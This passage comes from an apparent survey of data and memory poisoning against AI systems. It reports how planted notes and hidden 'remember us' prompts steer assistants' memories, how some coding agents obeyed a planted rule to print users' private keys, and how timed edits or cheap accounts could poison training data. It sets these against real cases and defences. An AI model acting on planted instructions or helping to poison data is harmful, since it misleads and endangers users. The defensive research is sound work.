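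In Zang and colleagues' tests, GhostWriter succeeded only 32.0% of the time. Those tests used different tasks and mostly different memory systems, and the correct answers were already in memory. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the attack would work on a particular product.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested their attack on commercial assistants through the assistants' ordinary websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude, running Sonnet 4.6, each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This is good evidence that the attack works outside the laboratory, but 96% is not its general success rate, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. In the laboratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of false memories about things like preferences and beliefs, but only 6.5% of those meant to direct later actions. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% and 91.5%,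 respectively.

The website tests covered only whether the planted memory was saved. In the laboratory, the complete attack worked in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, when the planted memory concerned preferences or beliefs and the later question was on a related topic. For memories meant to direct actions, the range was 3% to 66%. When the later question was unrelated, the attack worked in no more than 5% of cases on any model.

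When an agent keeps its memory in files, its resistance to a few handwritten attacks is weak evidence that it would resist an optimised one. Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make Claude Code or Codex copy outside instructions into their own memory files, but they tried this only informally. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to write attack emails. In 56 test cases, a single email planted a false memory, kept it out of the agent's reply and changed the agent's later behaviour 87.5% of the time in OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The rate was 71.4% for an agent built with Claude Code's development kit.

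### Is this an attack on training?

Memory poisoning is arguably not a training attack, because the model's parameters stay the same and the attacker does not have to outweigh thousands of honest examples. Gadgil and colleagues compare it to stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's code and later delivers it to other visitors. On this view, memory poisoning is a prompt injection that is stored and takes effect later.

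The argument for calling this poisoning is that these assistants learn from use through memory, and a planted note meets the deletion test set out earlier. The note also need not contain an instruction, in which case it works more like bad training data than an injected command. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plain false statements, such as one telling a user with 20 Spotify playlists that they had 15. These made up 1.2% of the stored memories and reduced accuracy on 120 questions from 85.0% to 30.0%.

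The second argument is more convincing on whether this counts as poisoning, because the attacker wants a lasting change. But calling it a "training attack" would mislead a developer about how to fix it, since retraining the model would leave the note in place. The distinction disappears if the developer later trains on the affected sessions, because deleting the note would no longer remove all its effects.

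### Who is affected and how to repair the damage

| What the attacker poisons | Who it can affect | When it takes effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's memory | That user and the people they deal with | The next relevant session | Delete the note and any copies |
| A shared workspace | Everyone whose agent uses it | The next session that loads the file | Restore an earlier version |
| A web page that assistants fetch live | Anyone whose assistant fetches it | At once | Correct or remove the page |
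| A web page collected for training | Potentially every user of the model | After the next release | Retrain, or restore an earlier model |

A person can delete a poisoned entry from an agent's memory, but the poison may have spread by then. An agent that acts on a false note may save a record of what it did, creating a second poisoned note. With optimised poison in A-MEM, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found later copies or rewritten notes in 63% of the tasks where the agent recalled any poison. In 13%, it recalled only those later notes, so deleting the original would not have helped.

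The damage can also spread from memory into a project's code. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule telling coding agents to add code that prints the user's private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones, apparently because it found the code already in the project. Claude Opus 4.7 always refused, but all ten times it left the rule in the file, where a weaker model could find it later.

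### Pages fetched live and pages collected for training

A web page can influence an assistant's answers when the assistant fetches it to answer a question or has saved a note about it. If the owner corrects or removes a poisoned page, new answers stop depending on the fetched page unless the assistant uses a stored copy. A saved note can still carry the poisoned content into later answers.

If a developer collects the page for training, the collected copy has no effect until the next model comes out. Taking the page down after collection does not remove the copy from the dataset, and deleting that copy does not change a model already trained on it.

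A page fetched live competes only with the handful of other pages the assistant reads for the same question, while one in a training set competes with everything else there on the subject. Even in training, though, a few hundred documents were enough to create a simple backdoor whose cue appeared nowhere else in the set.

Timing matters most for pages that outsiders can edit, such as those of an online encyclopedia. Suppose volunteers reverse a malicious edit after 30 minutes. If a developer copies the page once, at a random moment in a 30-day month, the chance of copying the edit is 30 minutes out of 43,200, or about 0.07%. If the attacker knows the hour in which the developer will copy the page and makes the edit at the start of that hour, the chance rises to 50%. If the edit is copied, the false version stays in the dataset even after volunteers correct the public page. Attackers could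 learn the hour from a published schedule or from the times of the developer's earlier visits.

With live fetching, the same short edit would affect only the questions asked during those 30 minutes. A developer can make such edits harder to time by collecting pages at unpredictable moments, or by using only versions that have stayed up for several days. Waiting makes the data less recent.

An attacker may also be able to take over a web page after it is chosen for a dataset but before a developer downloads it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents each developer downloads later. If a listed domain's registration lapses, an attacker can register it and choose what developers download from then on.

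### Recording where each note came from

A memory system can label each note with its source and give notes from outside less weight. The difficulty is choosing how much less. Karunanidhi tested a system that ranks notes mainly by adding two terms:

0.60 × similarity to the question + 0.15 × trust

Notes from the user's own conversations had a trust value of 0.7 and outside notes had 0. This gave the user's notes a lead of 0.105 points, which an outside note could overcome if it was 0.175 more similar to the question. The poisoned notes reused the wording of the questions and were 0.32 more similar, so the defence had almost no effect, with accuracy at 31.7% compared with 30.0% without it.

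Changing the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust raised accuracy to 47.5%, but it also excluded legitimate outside notes. When the correct answers came from outside and there was no attack, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the software and had little reason to exaggerate these failures. He suggests instead limiting how many of the recalled notes may come from outside, but he has not built this.

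Labels also fail if an attacker can disguise the source. In a synthetic test, *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) passed poisoned content through a tool that the agent trusted, and the attack succeeded every time. It never succeeded when the system traced the content back to its original source, but tracing also made the system reject a correct update from an untrusted source.

### Keeping outside text away from memory

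Developers can instead mark outside text and tell the model not to save anything from it. When Pulipaka and colleagues did this, GPT-5.5 saved 4.6% of false memories about preferences and beliefs, down from 99.8%. But GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 78.8%, so the defence depends heavily on the model following the instruction.

A stricter method is to restrict the memory tool. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, reports that this was the only one of six kinds of defence that worked in an earlier set of tests. It makes the assistant less convenient, because an assistant that cannot save anything while reading email also cannot remember that a client has moved a deadline.

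### Checking notes when saving and recalling them

Other systems use a language model to check notes both when they enter memory and when the assistant recalls them. *HEAMS* (2026) tested 360 attacks of six types on a memory system called MilaMem. The poison influenced 60% of answers without checks and 11.4% with both checks.

Torres and colleagues obtained similar results against GhostWriter. Their strictest checks covered a note's source, its potential for harm and whether it contradicted other memories. The average attack success rate fell below 12% with three of the four language models and to 20% with the smallest. In the design they examined most closely, answer quality fell by no more than about 0.04 on a standard 0-to-1 measure. But the attackers did not know about the checks and might have done better if they had.

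Checks on wording alone can miss false statements. The filter in Karunanidhi's system caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in a separate test but none of the 360 false statements, because nothing in their wording showed that they were false. Comparing stored notes with each other can help if the memory already holds the truth. Zang and colleagues tried eight defences against PipePoison, and resolving contradictions between memories worked best, cutting the attack's success rate from 67–73% to 41–48%.

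### Expiry and asking the user

Deleting notes after a fixed time would limit how long a planted note can influence the agent, but it would also delete useful information. A milder method gives older notes less weight. After 100 further sessions, this reduced PipePoison's success to 57–66% if the newer notes were on other subjects, and to 49–59% if they were on the same subject. Either method could be less effective if the agent copies the poisoned content into new notes, because the copies would have newer dates.

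Asking the user before saving a note would expose many attacks, if the request shows the exact note and its source. None of the experiments above measured how often people would approve a poisoned note. A user would probably reject an order to copy every email to a stranger, but might well approve a colleague's new address. Frequent requests would also annoy people, who might start approving them without reading. An agent working in the background has nobody to ask, so it would have to hold its notes until the user returns.

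## Documented cases and what the evidence shows

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, so they knew what had gone into each system and could measure what changed. Real incidents are harder to judge because outsiders rarely see a company's training data. The useful questions about each case below are who supplied the inputs, whether the system learned from them, what harm followed and what evidence supports the answers. Often it is fairly clear who supplied the inputs but unclear whether the system learned from them.

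### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as Fortune (2016) reported. Within hours Tay was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. A week later the company accidentally put Tay back online during a test. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis and then got stuck repeating one message several times a second until Microsoft shut it down again.

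Hostile users almost certainly provoked Tay's worst tweets. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes the campaign to users of the message board 4chan. It is less clear what those users exploited, and Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. On 24 March, Microsoft first said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson said the same day that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". A day later, in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but did not say what the vulnerability was. The first statement describes a failure of learning, but the other two are equally consistent with users misusing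 a feature.

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user typed next (Walker, 2016). Deleting a dictated message would remove the resulting tweet but would not necessarily change Tay's later replies, so dictation alone does not meet the test for poisoning.

flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on a security blog, makes the strongest case that dictation explains nearly everything. The blogger looked at tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and concluded that the offensive ones were "almost always" dictated. The post also cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student, who argued that Tay used ALICE, an open-source library of hand-written conversation rules, or something similar. In his view, Microsoft had simply failed to remove the rule for repeating things.

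This argument is good but incomplete. The blogger gives no count, and Thomas had to infer from outside what software Tay ran on. The post also quotes The Verge, which searched Tay's tweets and found that "many" of the nastiest ones were copied from users. But The Verge's article, which Zeus News reproduces, also reports that some of the weirder ones came unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that "it was made up".

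Unprompted replies don't prove that Twitter users had taught Tay anything, either. An offensive reply could have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay, or from earlier messages in the same conversation. Evidence of poisoning would have to show that Tay answered uninvolved people differently because of what the attackers had typed. That would require Microsoft's logs and saved versions of the model, and the company's public statements included neither.

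MITRE ATLAS describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning. According to its entry, users skewed Tay's dataset through the "repeat after me" function, and Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. This could be true if Tay trained on its own conversations, because the messages it repeated on command would also have become training examples. But the entry does not explain how anyone distinguished learned language from repetition on command, and its references are Microsoft's apology, a magazine article and two other incident databases. Tay is often the first example people give of online poisoning, but it is much stronger evidence of coordinated abuse that embarrassed Microsoft than of outsiders retraining a model.

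### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein (2018), a Google employee, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In the terms used earlier, these were attempted integrity attacks through feedback.

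Google could see the false reports, which is strong evidence that real attackers try to poison a filter through its feedback button. Bursztein does not say whether the attackers succeeded, so the harm is unknown. He also does not say how many accounts took part, how Google distinguished them from honest users who pressed the wrong button, or whether the filter had trained on any of the false reports before Google noticed.

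Gmail's filter combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so false reports might have changed one part without letting any more spam through. The groups' repeated attempts don't show whether the method worked either. They may have come back because it did, which a spammer can check by opening a Gmail account and seeing whether a test message reaches the inbox. They may equally have come back because it had failed and reporting mail takes almost no effort.

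### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

The VirusTotal case began when McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, a type of malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived at VirusTotal within a short time. All had the same compile time (the recorded time at which a program was built), and their code was 74% to 98% similar. McAfee's researchers found that someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite the code of one piece of ransomware into many variants. Some variants could not run, but several security vendors still classified them as the same ransomware.

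The date of the uploads is uncertain. MITRE ATLAS gives only the year 2020. keithmanville's *added VirusTotal case-study* (2020) put the entry in the catalogue on 3 December 2020 and credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee. The uploads must therefore have happened by then, possibly earlier. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), in another database, is dated March 2023, but that is when AVID published its copy.

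Nobody has identified the uploader or the motive. MITRE ATLAS concludes that the variants "poisoned the dataset" that vendors' models use to identify this ransomware, but it lists no references, and its details do not establish this. Antivirus software that had never trained on the variants could still have recognised them, because they shared most of their code with the original. MITRE ATLAS also reports that vendors "started to classify" the files as ransomware, but this does not show that the classifiers changed, because no vendor could have classified the files before they existed.

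Stronger evidence would be a comparison between a classifier trained with the variants and one trained without them, or a sign that vendors had begun to flag harmless programs. Even if the classifiers did learn from the variants, they would mainly have learned to label broken copies of ransomware as ransomware, which seems a fairly mild error. The more visible harm was a misleading rise in reports of the family. The uploader might have intended that rise, or might just have been testing which changes got past antivirus software, which would be an attempt at evasion.

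The later label-spoofing experiments make deliberate poisoning through VirusTotal more believable in general. They can't tell us what this uploader was doing.

### One-star ratings for the CNN app

Bursztein also reports that in 2017 a group of 4chan users tried to lower the CNN app's ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. He calls this "feedback weaponization" and treats it as a form of data poisoning. His account is reasonably clear about who did this and why, but he does not say how far the ranking fell.

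It is unclear whether any model learned from the ratings. An app's displayed score can be a plain average. If an app had 100,000 ratings averaging 4 stars, 5,000 one-star ratings would lower the average to about 3.86 without any machine learning. If the stores also fed ratings into a model that ranked or recommended apps, the campaign would have reached it, but Bursztein mentions no such model. The case is decent evidence that people will organise to abuse a rating system, but it adds little to the evidence on poisoning.

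### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to help sabotage AI models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project supplies links to poisoned data, which consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Website owners hide these links in their pages so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect the data. The organisers say they regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. An anonymous source told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

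This campaign is the most plainly aimed at trained models of those covered here, but it has the least evidence of any effect. Landymore wrote within about a week of the launch that it was not yet clear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could simply filter the material out.

The 250-document backdoor is a poor guide to whether the project will succeed. That backdoor used a unique cue, while buggy code has to compete with all the working code for the same tasks, and models already train on plenty of code with accidental bugs. Developers can also test code by running it, whereas a false claim about history is harder to check.

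By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing data poisoning as a growing online protest movement that aims to make future versions of these models less reliable. The article is evidence of what the activists intend, but it does not establish that any model has become worse.

### False claims in live search results

Another group of activists did change what an AI product told people. In June 2026, AI-generated summaries in the search engine DuckDuckGo said that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that the story was a favourite joke of the Reddit group r/poisonai, whose members write misinformation for AI models to pick up. He also blames the AI for combining its sources badly.

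One of the group's posts claimed that Vice President Vance had infected Trump with a bite and had died at the age of 205. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls the group r/poison and puts its following at 46,000, although Reddit calls it r/poisonai in a statement in the same article. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the content "clearly satire".

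It is far more likely that DuckDuckGo's search engine found the hoax posts about Trump's death and passed them to an unchanged language model than that the model was trained on them. AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the false claim, which suggests training. However, the hoax dated the death to 7 June, and Dellinger reported the false answer on 25 June. DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. For training to explain the answer, one of those companies would have had to collect the posts, train a new version on them and supply it to DuckDuckGo in 18 days. The false answer has since disappeared.

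The harm seems to have been small. Nobody has reported how many people saw or believed the answer, and news about a living president is easy to check. The posts could still end up in a later model's training data, but accurate text about Trump would probably outweigh them.

A claim about an obscure subject competes with far fewer sources. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating his claims. Despite the post's title, that speed again suggests the chatbots were using live search rather than training data. The experiment is good evidence that one person with a website can supply the answer to a question nobody else has written about.

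Companies have a commercial reason to do the same. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had spammed a Reddit group for "biohackers", people who experiment on their own bodies, to influence answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI. This is potentially more harmful than the rabies hoax, because someone looking for health advice might well believe a post that reads like a customer's experience. Such posts again most likely reach the answers through live search, although AI companies also value Reddit posts as training data.

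*Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle carried in July, describes Reddit's response and notes that chatbots cite the site more often than almost any other source. In August, Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day and had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. These figures cover spam in general, so they can't be used to estimate how many people are trying to influence AI systems.

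Marketing is also hard to distinguish from poisoning. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that what these groups do is functionally similar to the way brands now write material for chatbots to find. Under the definition used here, both have the same intention to steer the system. Most of this activity falls outside the definition because the system stores nothing.

### Companies that plant notes in assistants' memories

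Advertisers can influence an AI assistant for longer by adding instructions to its stored memory. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described companies that put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. Some prompts also contained complete marketing copy, including a list of product features.

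Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The companies did not need much skill. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a package called CiteMET, that supply ready-made buttons. Vendors describe the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

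These are well-documented attempts at memory poisoning. The wording of the prompts makes the companies' intent clear, and Microsoft published examples with the names removed. There are probably many more such prompts than were counted, because the count covers only links found in email, and these buttons usually appear on web pages.

Microsoft counted prompts but did not report how often the attempts worked. It gave no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how many later recommendations changed. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. To illustrate the method, Microsoft used an invented website, which then appeared in an assistant's memory as a trusted source. MITRE ATLAS describes a similar demonstration, in which a researcher hid text in a shared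 Google document and ChatGPT saved a list of false facts from it. The method can therefore work, and at least one of the 31 companies has probably succeeded.

The harm is still hypothetical. Microsoft's account opens with a finance director who spends millions on a cloud provider because of a planted note, and adds that "this isn't a thought experiment". The attempts to plant such notes are real, but the finance director and the provider are imaginary, as are the examples of a ruined small business and a child exposed to an unsafe game.

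### The cases by strength of evidence

The table ranks the cases by how strong the evidence is that they lastingly changed what a system had learned or stored. Cases in which the system probably only fetched a live page come last, even though their effect on the system's answers is well documented.

| Case | What the inputs could alter | Evidence of an attempt | Evidence of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
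| Companies' "remember us" prompts, 2026 | Stored memory | Strong: 50 prompts from 31 companies | Moderate: demonstrations work, but nobody has counted altered memories |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | A trained filter | Strong: Google saw the reports | Unknown: Google gave no results |
| Tay, 2016 | A trained model, if it learned from its chats | Strong: the tweets were public | Weak: users dictated many of the worst tweets |
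| VirusTotal, 2020 or earlier | Vendors' trained classifiers | Moderate: someone made the variants, for unknown reasons | Weak: an inference from how vendors labelled them |
| CNN app, 2017 | App rankings | Moderate: one account, from a Google researcher | None that a model learned |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Future trained models | Strong: a public appeal | None |
| Peptide sellers on Reddit, 2026 | Mostly live search results | Moderate: a news investigation | None |
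| Rabies hoax and hot-dog page, 2026 | Live search results | Strong: the authors were open about it | None: the answers changed, but probably not the models |

None of these cases has published proof that outsiders changed a trained model in the way they wanted. Gmail is the most likely place for this to have happened, because the attackers had a financial motive, a direct way to influence the training data and many chances to try.

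### Why successful attacks may go unreported

This lack of proof is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the attacks most likely to succeed, such as the five-file attack on TikTok, are also the hardest to notice. Suppose attackers carry out 20 indiscriminate attacks and 80 targeted ones, and companies notice 90% of the first kind but only 5% of the second. The companies would then know about 18 indiscriminate attacks and four targeted ones, and would wrongly conclude that indiscriminate attacks were more common.

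A company also needs good records to find out what happened. When keithmanville added the VirusTotal case to the catalogue in 2020, the accompanying text included a warning that machine-learning systems in production had "little to no logging and alerting". Large companies have probably improved since then. But a company that has not kept its old training data cannot remove the suspicious inputs and retrain to see what difference they made.

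Companies that find an attack have reasons not to disclose it, since an announcement would embarrass them and could help the next attacker. Bursztein advises services to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and to delay what they do give. Announcing that a campaign of false reports had shifted Gmail's filter would give attackers very useful feedback, so his silence about the results is to be expected whether or not the attacks worked.

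Attackers also differ in how much they want people to know about their attacks. Activists and pranksters need publicity, so they account for many of the public cases. A spammer whose false reports are working has good reason to keep them secret.

### Why ordinary failures may look like attacks

When a system that learns from its users goes wrong in public, blaming hostile outsiders is convenient, and people who hear only about the attack may overlook poor design. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for Tay's behaviour. There was one, but Fortune pointed out that the company had apparently not even set up automatic filters for particular offensive terms.

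A model may also pick up bad behavior without an attacker. Honest votes probably helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, and Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls because of how Cursor chose its training examples. If neither company had explained what went wrong, an outsider could easily have suspected sabotage. Votes from many people who like flattery can look very similar to votes from accounts that one person controls.

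It can be hard to tell who was behind a real attack, because the person who seems to benefit may be the victim. Bursztein warns that attackers sometimes buy fake likes for a stranger's post, either to cover their own tracks or to get the stranger punished.

Incident databases can make weak evidence look stronger. At least two of them list the VirusTotal case, with different dates, but both entries rely on the same account from McAfee. Entries can also misstate numbers. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, changed Microsoft's 50 prompts from 31 companies to "over 50 companies". Anyone who counts cases to estimate how common poisoning is should first check the original source of each one.

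## Input validation, rate limits and checks before release

Companies seldom publish details of attacks on their training data, so there is little evidence from live services about which defences worked. In principle, a developer could stop a false vote at three points. It could reject the vote when checking incoming data, give it too little weight in training to change the model, or catch its effect when testing the new version before release. If the developer discovers the attack only after release, it has to repair the damage.

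### Format, origin and plausibility

Input validation means checking each item before it enters the training data. The simplest checks are on format. A service can reject a rating of 50 on a five-star scale, or an email containing 90,000 different words. The email check would have stopped the original form of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. Limits on size and value also reduce the effect an accepted item can have. In the averaging example, an attacker with 5% of the inputs could not hold the average above 0.1 once the system rejected inputs above 2.

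The service can check a vote's origin by confirming in its own records that the model gave that answer to that account. This prevents an attacker from submitting an invented answer with an upvote attached. The check is worth having because, in experiments by Hillel and colleagues, false statements placed directly in the training data worked far better than votes on answers the model had produced.

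Someone might also alter honest data after the service has collected it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from four countries, recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to reveal such changes. They are valuable against the bandit attacks described earlier, which took little effort only because the attacker could change other people's rewards.

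A signature shows only that the data have not changed since someone signed them, so it cannot reveal that a vote was dishonest when the service recorded it. The NSA similarly says that content credentials, which are signed labels that record where a media file came from, cannot establish whether the content is true.

The NSA also advises organisations to use only authoritative sources where they can, but a company whose product learns from the public can't follow that advice without giving up the public's data. One compromise is to train only on data from a known group. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Training each version only on data from its organisation's staff would keep out strangers' data, although one dishonest employee would have more influence because there would be so few contributors.

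Plausibility checks flag behaviour that is unlikely in a real user, such as voting on a long answer within a second. Attackers can usually imitate the expected behaviour. The researchers who injected fake views into YouTube's recommender had to play each video long enough for the view to count. This slowed them down, but a script could play the videos.

The coin-toss vote passes all these checks. It has the right format, the model did write the answer, and honest people sometimes upvote wrong answers too. Only the voter's intention makes it poisoning, and the service has no record of that. Bursztein therefore advises services to assess whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals, rather than let it trigger a penalty directly. For example, a spam filter could give a "not spam" report less weight if the sender already has a bad reputation, so that an attacker has to fake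 the reputation as well as the report.

### What a cap is worth

A service that cannot recognise false votes can still limit how many each person casts. Bursztein recommends ensuring that a small group of users or IP addresses cannot supply a large fraction of the training data. A service can cap the number of examples it accepts from each user, or give each additional example from the same user less weight.

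Suppose 100 poisoned votes are enough, as they were in one test on a small language model, and each account may contribute five per training period. The attacker needs 20 accounts instead of one. In general,

cost of accounts = (votes needed / cap per account) × price of an account

Getting a new account through text-message verification often costs very little. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge for this across more than 500 platforms. The table applies the index's average prices for the year to July 2025 to the example.

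| Country of the phone number | Average price | 20 accounts (cap of five votes) | 100 accounts (cap of one vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98.60 | $493 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64.80 | $324 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.20 | $26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.00 | $10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.60 | $8 |

These sums are rough lower estimates, because some verifications fail and an attacker may also need different internet addresses and time to operate the accounts. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another, largely because platforms blocked virtual phone numbers. If the attacker pays for every attempt, 20 working accounts at a 21% success rate would take about 95 attempts and cost about $25 at the average US price, which is still trivial for a business that wants to promote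 a product.

A service can influence the price of an account. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts, whose phone numbers reveal their country, averaged $1.02 and $0.89, compared with $0.10 for X and Instagram. Stricter verification also turns away honest people who have no suitable phone or do not want to identify themselves.

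Caps work much better with random sampling. In the earlier example of a company that trains on 10,000 votes out of ten million, the attacker had to cast about 100,000 votes to get 100 into the training set. With a cap of five votes per account, the attacker would need 20,000 accounts, or $5,200 at the US price. That price might not deter a determined attacker, but 20,000 accounts that behave alike are far easier to notice than 20.

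A softer kind of cap gives each further vote from an account less weight. If the first vote counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, five votes have a combined weight of 2.28 and a hundred have 5.19. To reach a total weight of 100, an attacker needs 44 accounts that cast five votes each, or 20 that cast a hundred. The rule also discounts votes from honest users, so 100 careful spam reports from one enthusiast count for little more than single reports from five people.

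Bursztein says the widespread use of rate limits is a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

A cap on each account's share of all votes can also miss an attack on an obscure subject, where 20 accounts may supply every vote. A developer could require votes from, say, 50 established accounts before training on a subject. That rule would block the 20 accounts but also stop the model from learning about little-used software libraries, where honest feedback may be especially useful.

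### Making accounts earn influence

New accounts are cheap because they are interchangeable, so a service can make them less useful to attackers by giving newcomers little influence. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes one way to do this, the influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007.

The recommender predicts how one person, the target, will rate an item, and revises the prediction as other people's ratings arrive. It records how far each rating moved the prediction. If the target later rates the item, the recommender can calculate whether that move reduced the error or increased it. An account earns credit for reducing errors and loses credit for increasing them. On the next item, the recommender scales down the account's influence so that the most harm it could do is

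c/n + the net improvement the account has made so far

Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the service should withstand, and *c* is the total damage allowed. Each account can therefore do at most c/n of net damage, so an attacker with up to *n* accounts can add at most *c* to the recommender's error, summed over all items. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many of the other users are honest, but it does require some technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy.

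In a simplified version, the system predicts the chance that Ana will like a film, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if she likes it and 0 if she does not. With *n* at 100 and *c* at 1, a new account starts with an allowance of 0.01, which lets it move the prediction 1% of the way towards its own rating. If the prediction is 0.5 and the account gives the film a 1, the prediction becomes 0.505. If Ana then likes the film, the squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.245, and the allowance rises to 0.015. If she dislikes it, the allowance falls to 0.005.

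An account that keeps rating films correctly when the prediction is 0.5 increases its allowance by about half with each rating at first. After 13 correct ratings the allowance passes 1, and the next rating counts in full. To withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the service would start newcomers at 0.0001, and an account would need 24 correct ratings to reach full influence. Because the allowance compounds, this hundredfold increase in protection less than doubles the number of correct ratings needed.

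During that wait, the recommender largely ignores honest newcomers' ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from each honest rater, across all the items they rate, is at most proportional to log(n/c). They also proved that any method with the same guarantee must lose that much in the worst case, up to a constant factor. An informed newcomer and a random guesser look alike until each has rated many items, so limiting the guesser also limits the newcomer. If the attacker can create unlimited accounts, a robust recommender has to ignore everyone's ratings, so the developer must estimate how many accounts an attacker could afford.

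The loss is small for someone who rates hundreds of films, but large for someone who rates only five and may never gain much influence. Real tastes are also less predictable than in the example, so the wait would usually be longer than 13 ratings. The benefit is that people who want influence do best by rating honestly.

The limiter is weaker against a targeted attack because it restricts net damage across all items, not the damage to any one item. Resnick and Sami chose this design so that informative raters could gain influence over time. But an attacker can build up influence by rating other films honestly, then use all of it to misrate the target film. Overall accuracy may be no worse than if the account had never existed, yet the attacker still gets the false recommendation. Each account does have to do some useful work first, because copying earlier ratings gains little influence when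 the prediction already reflects them.

Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate change in a prediction, so an attacker might submit ratings that do no harm on their own but distort how the recommender interprets later ones. The method also needs the target's own rating to show which predictions were right. A chatbot's developer has no equivalent for most votes, because nobody later reveals which answer was right.

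Attackers can also buy accounts that have earned a good reputation. The Cambridge researchers found that smaller vendors resell existing accounts or build them up by hand. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists shops advertising "high trust" Google Ads accounts and TikTok accounts that have apparently passed China's identity checks. These advertisements suggest that reputation has a market price, though they don't prove that the accounts work. Real users may sell their influence as well. Resnick and Sami mention a side market in which people paid to have articles rated highly on Digg, a site where users voted on news.

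*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the harm each malicious user can do, and the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user. Because the limit applies to each user separately, an attacker could do more harm with more accounts, so the price of an account would still matter.

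### Testing the new version

If enough false votes get through, the developer can still stop the attack by testing the new model. Bursztein recommends a golden dataset, a curated set of attacks and normal content that every version must classify correctly before release. He also recommends comparing the new version with the old one. In a dark launch, both process the same live traffic, but users see only the old version's results. The developer can also run an A/B test or backtest the new version on past data.

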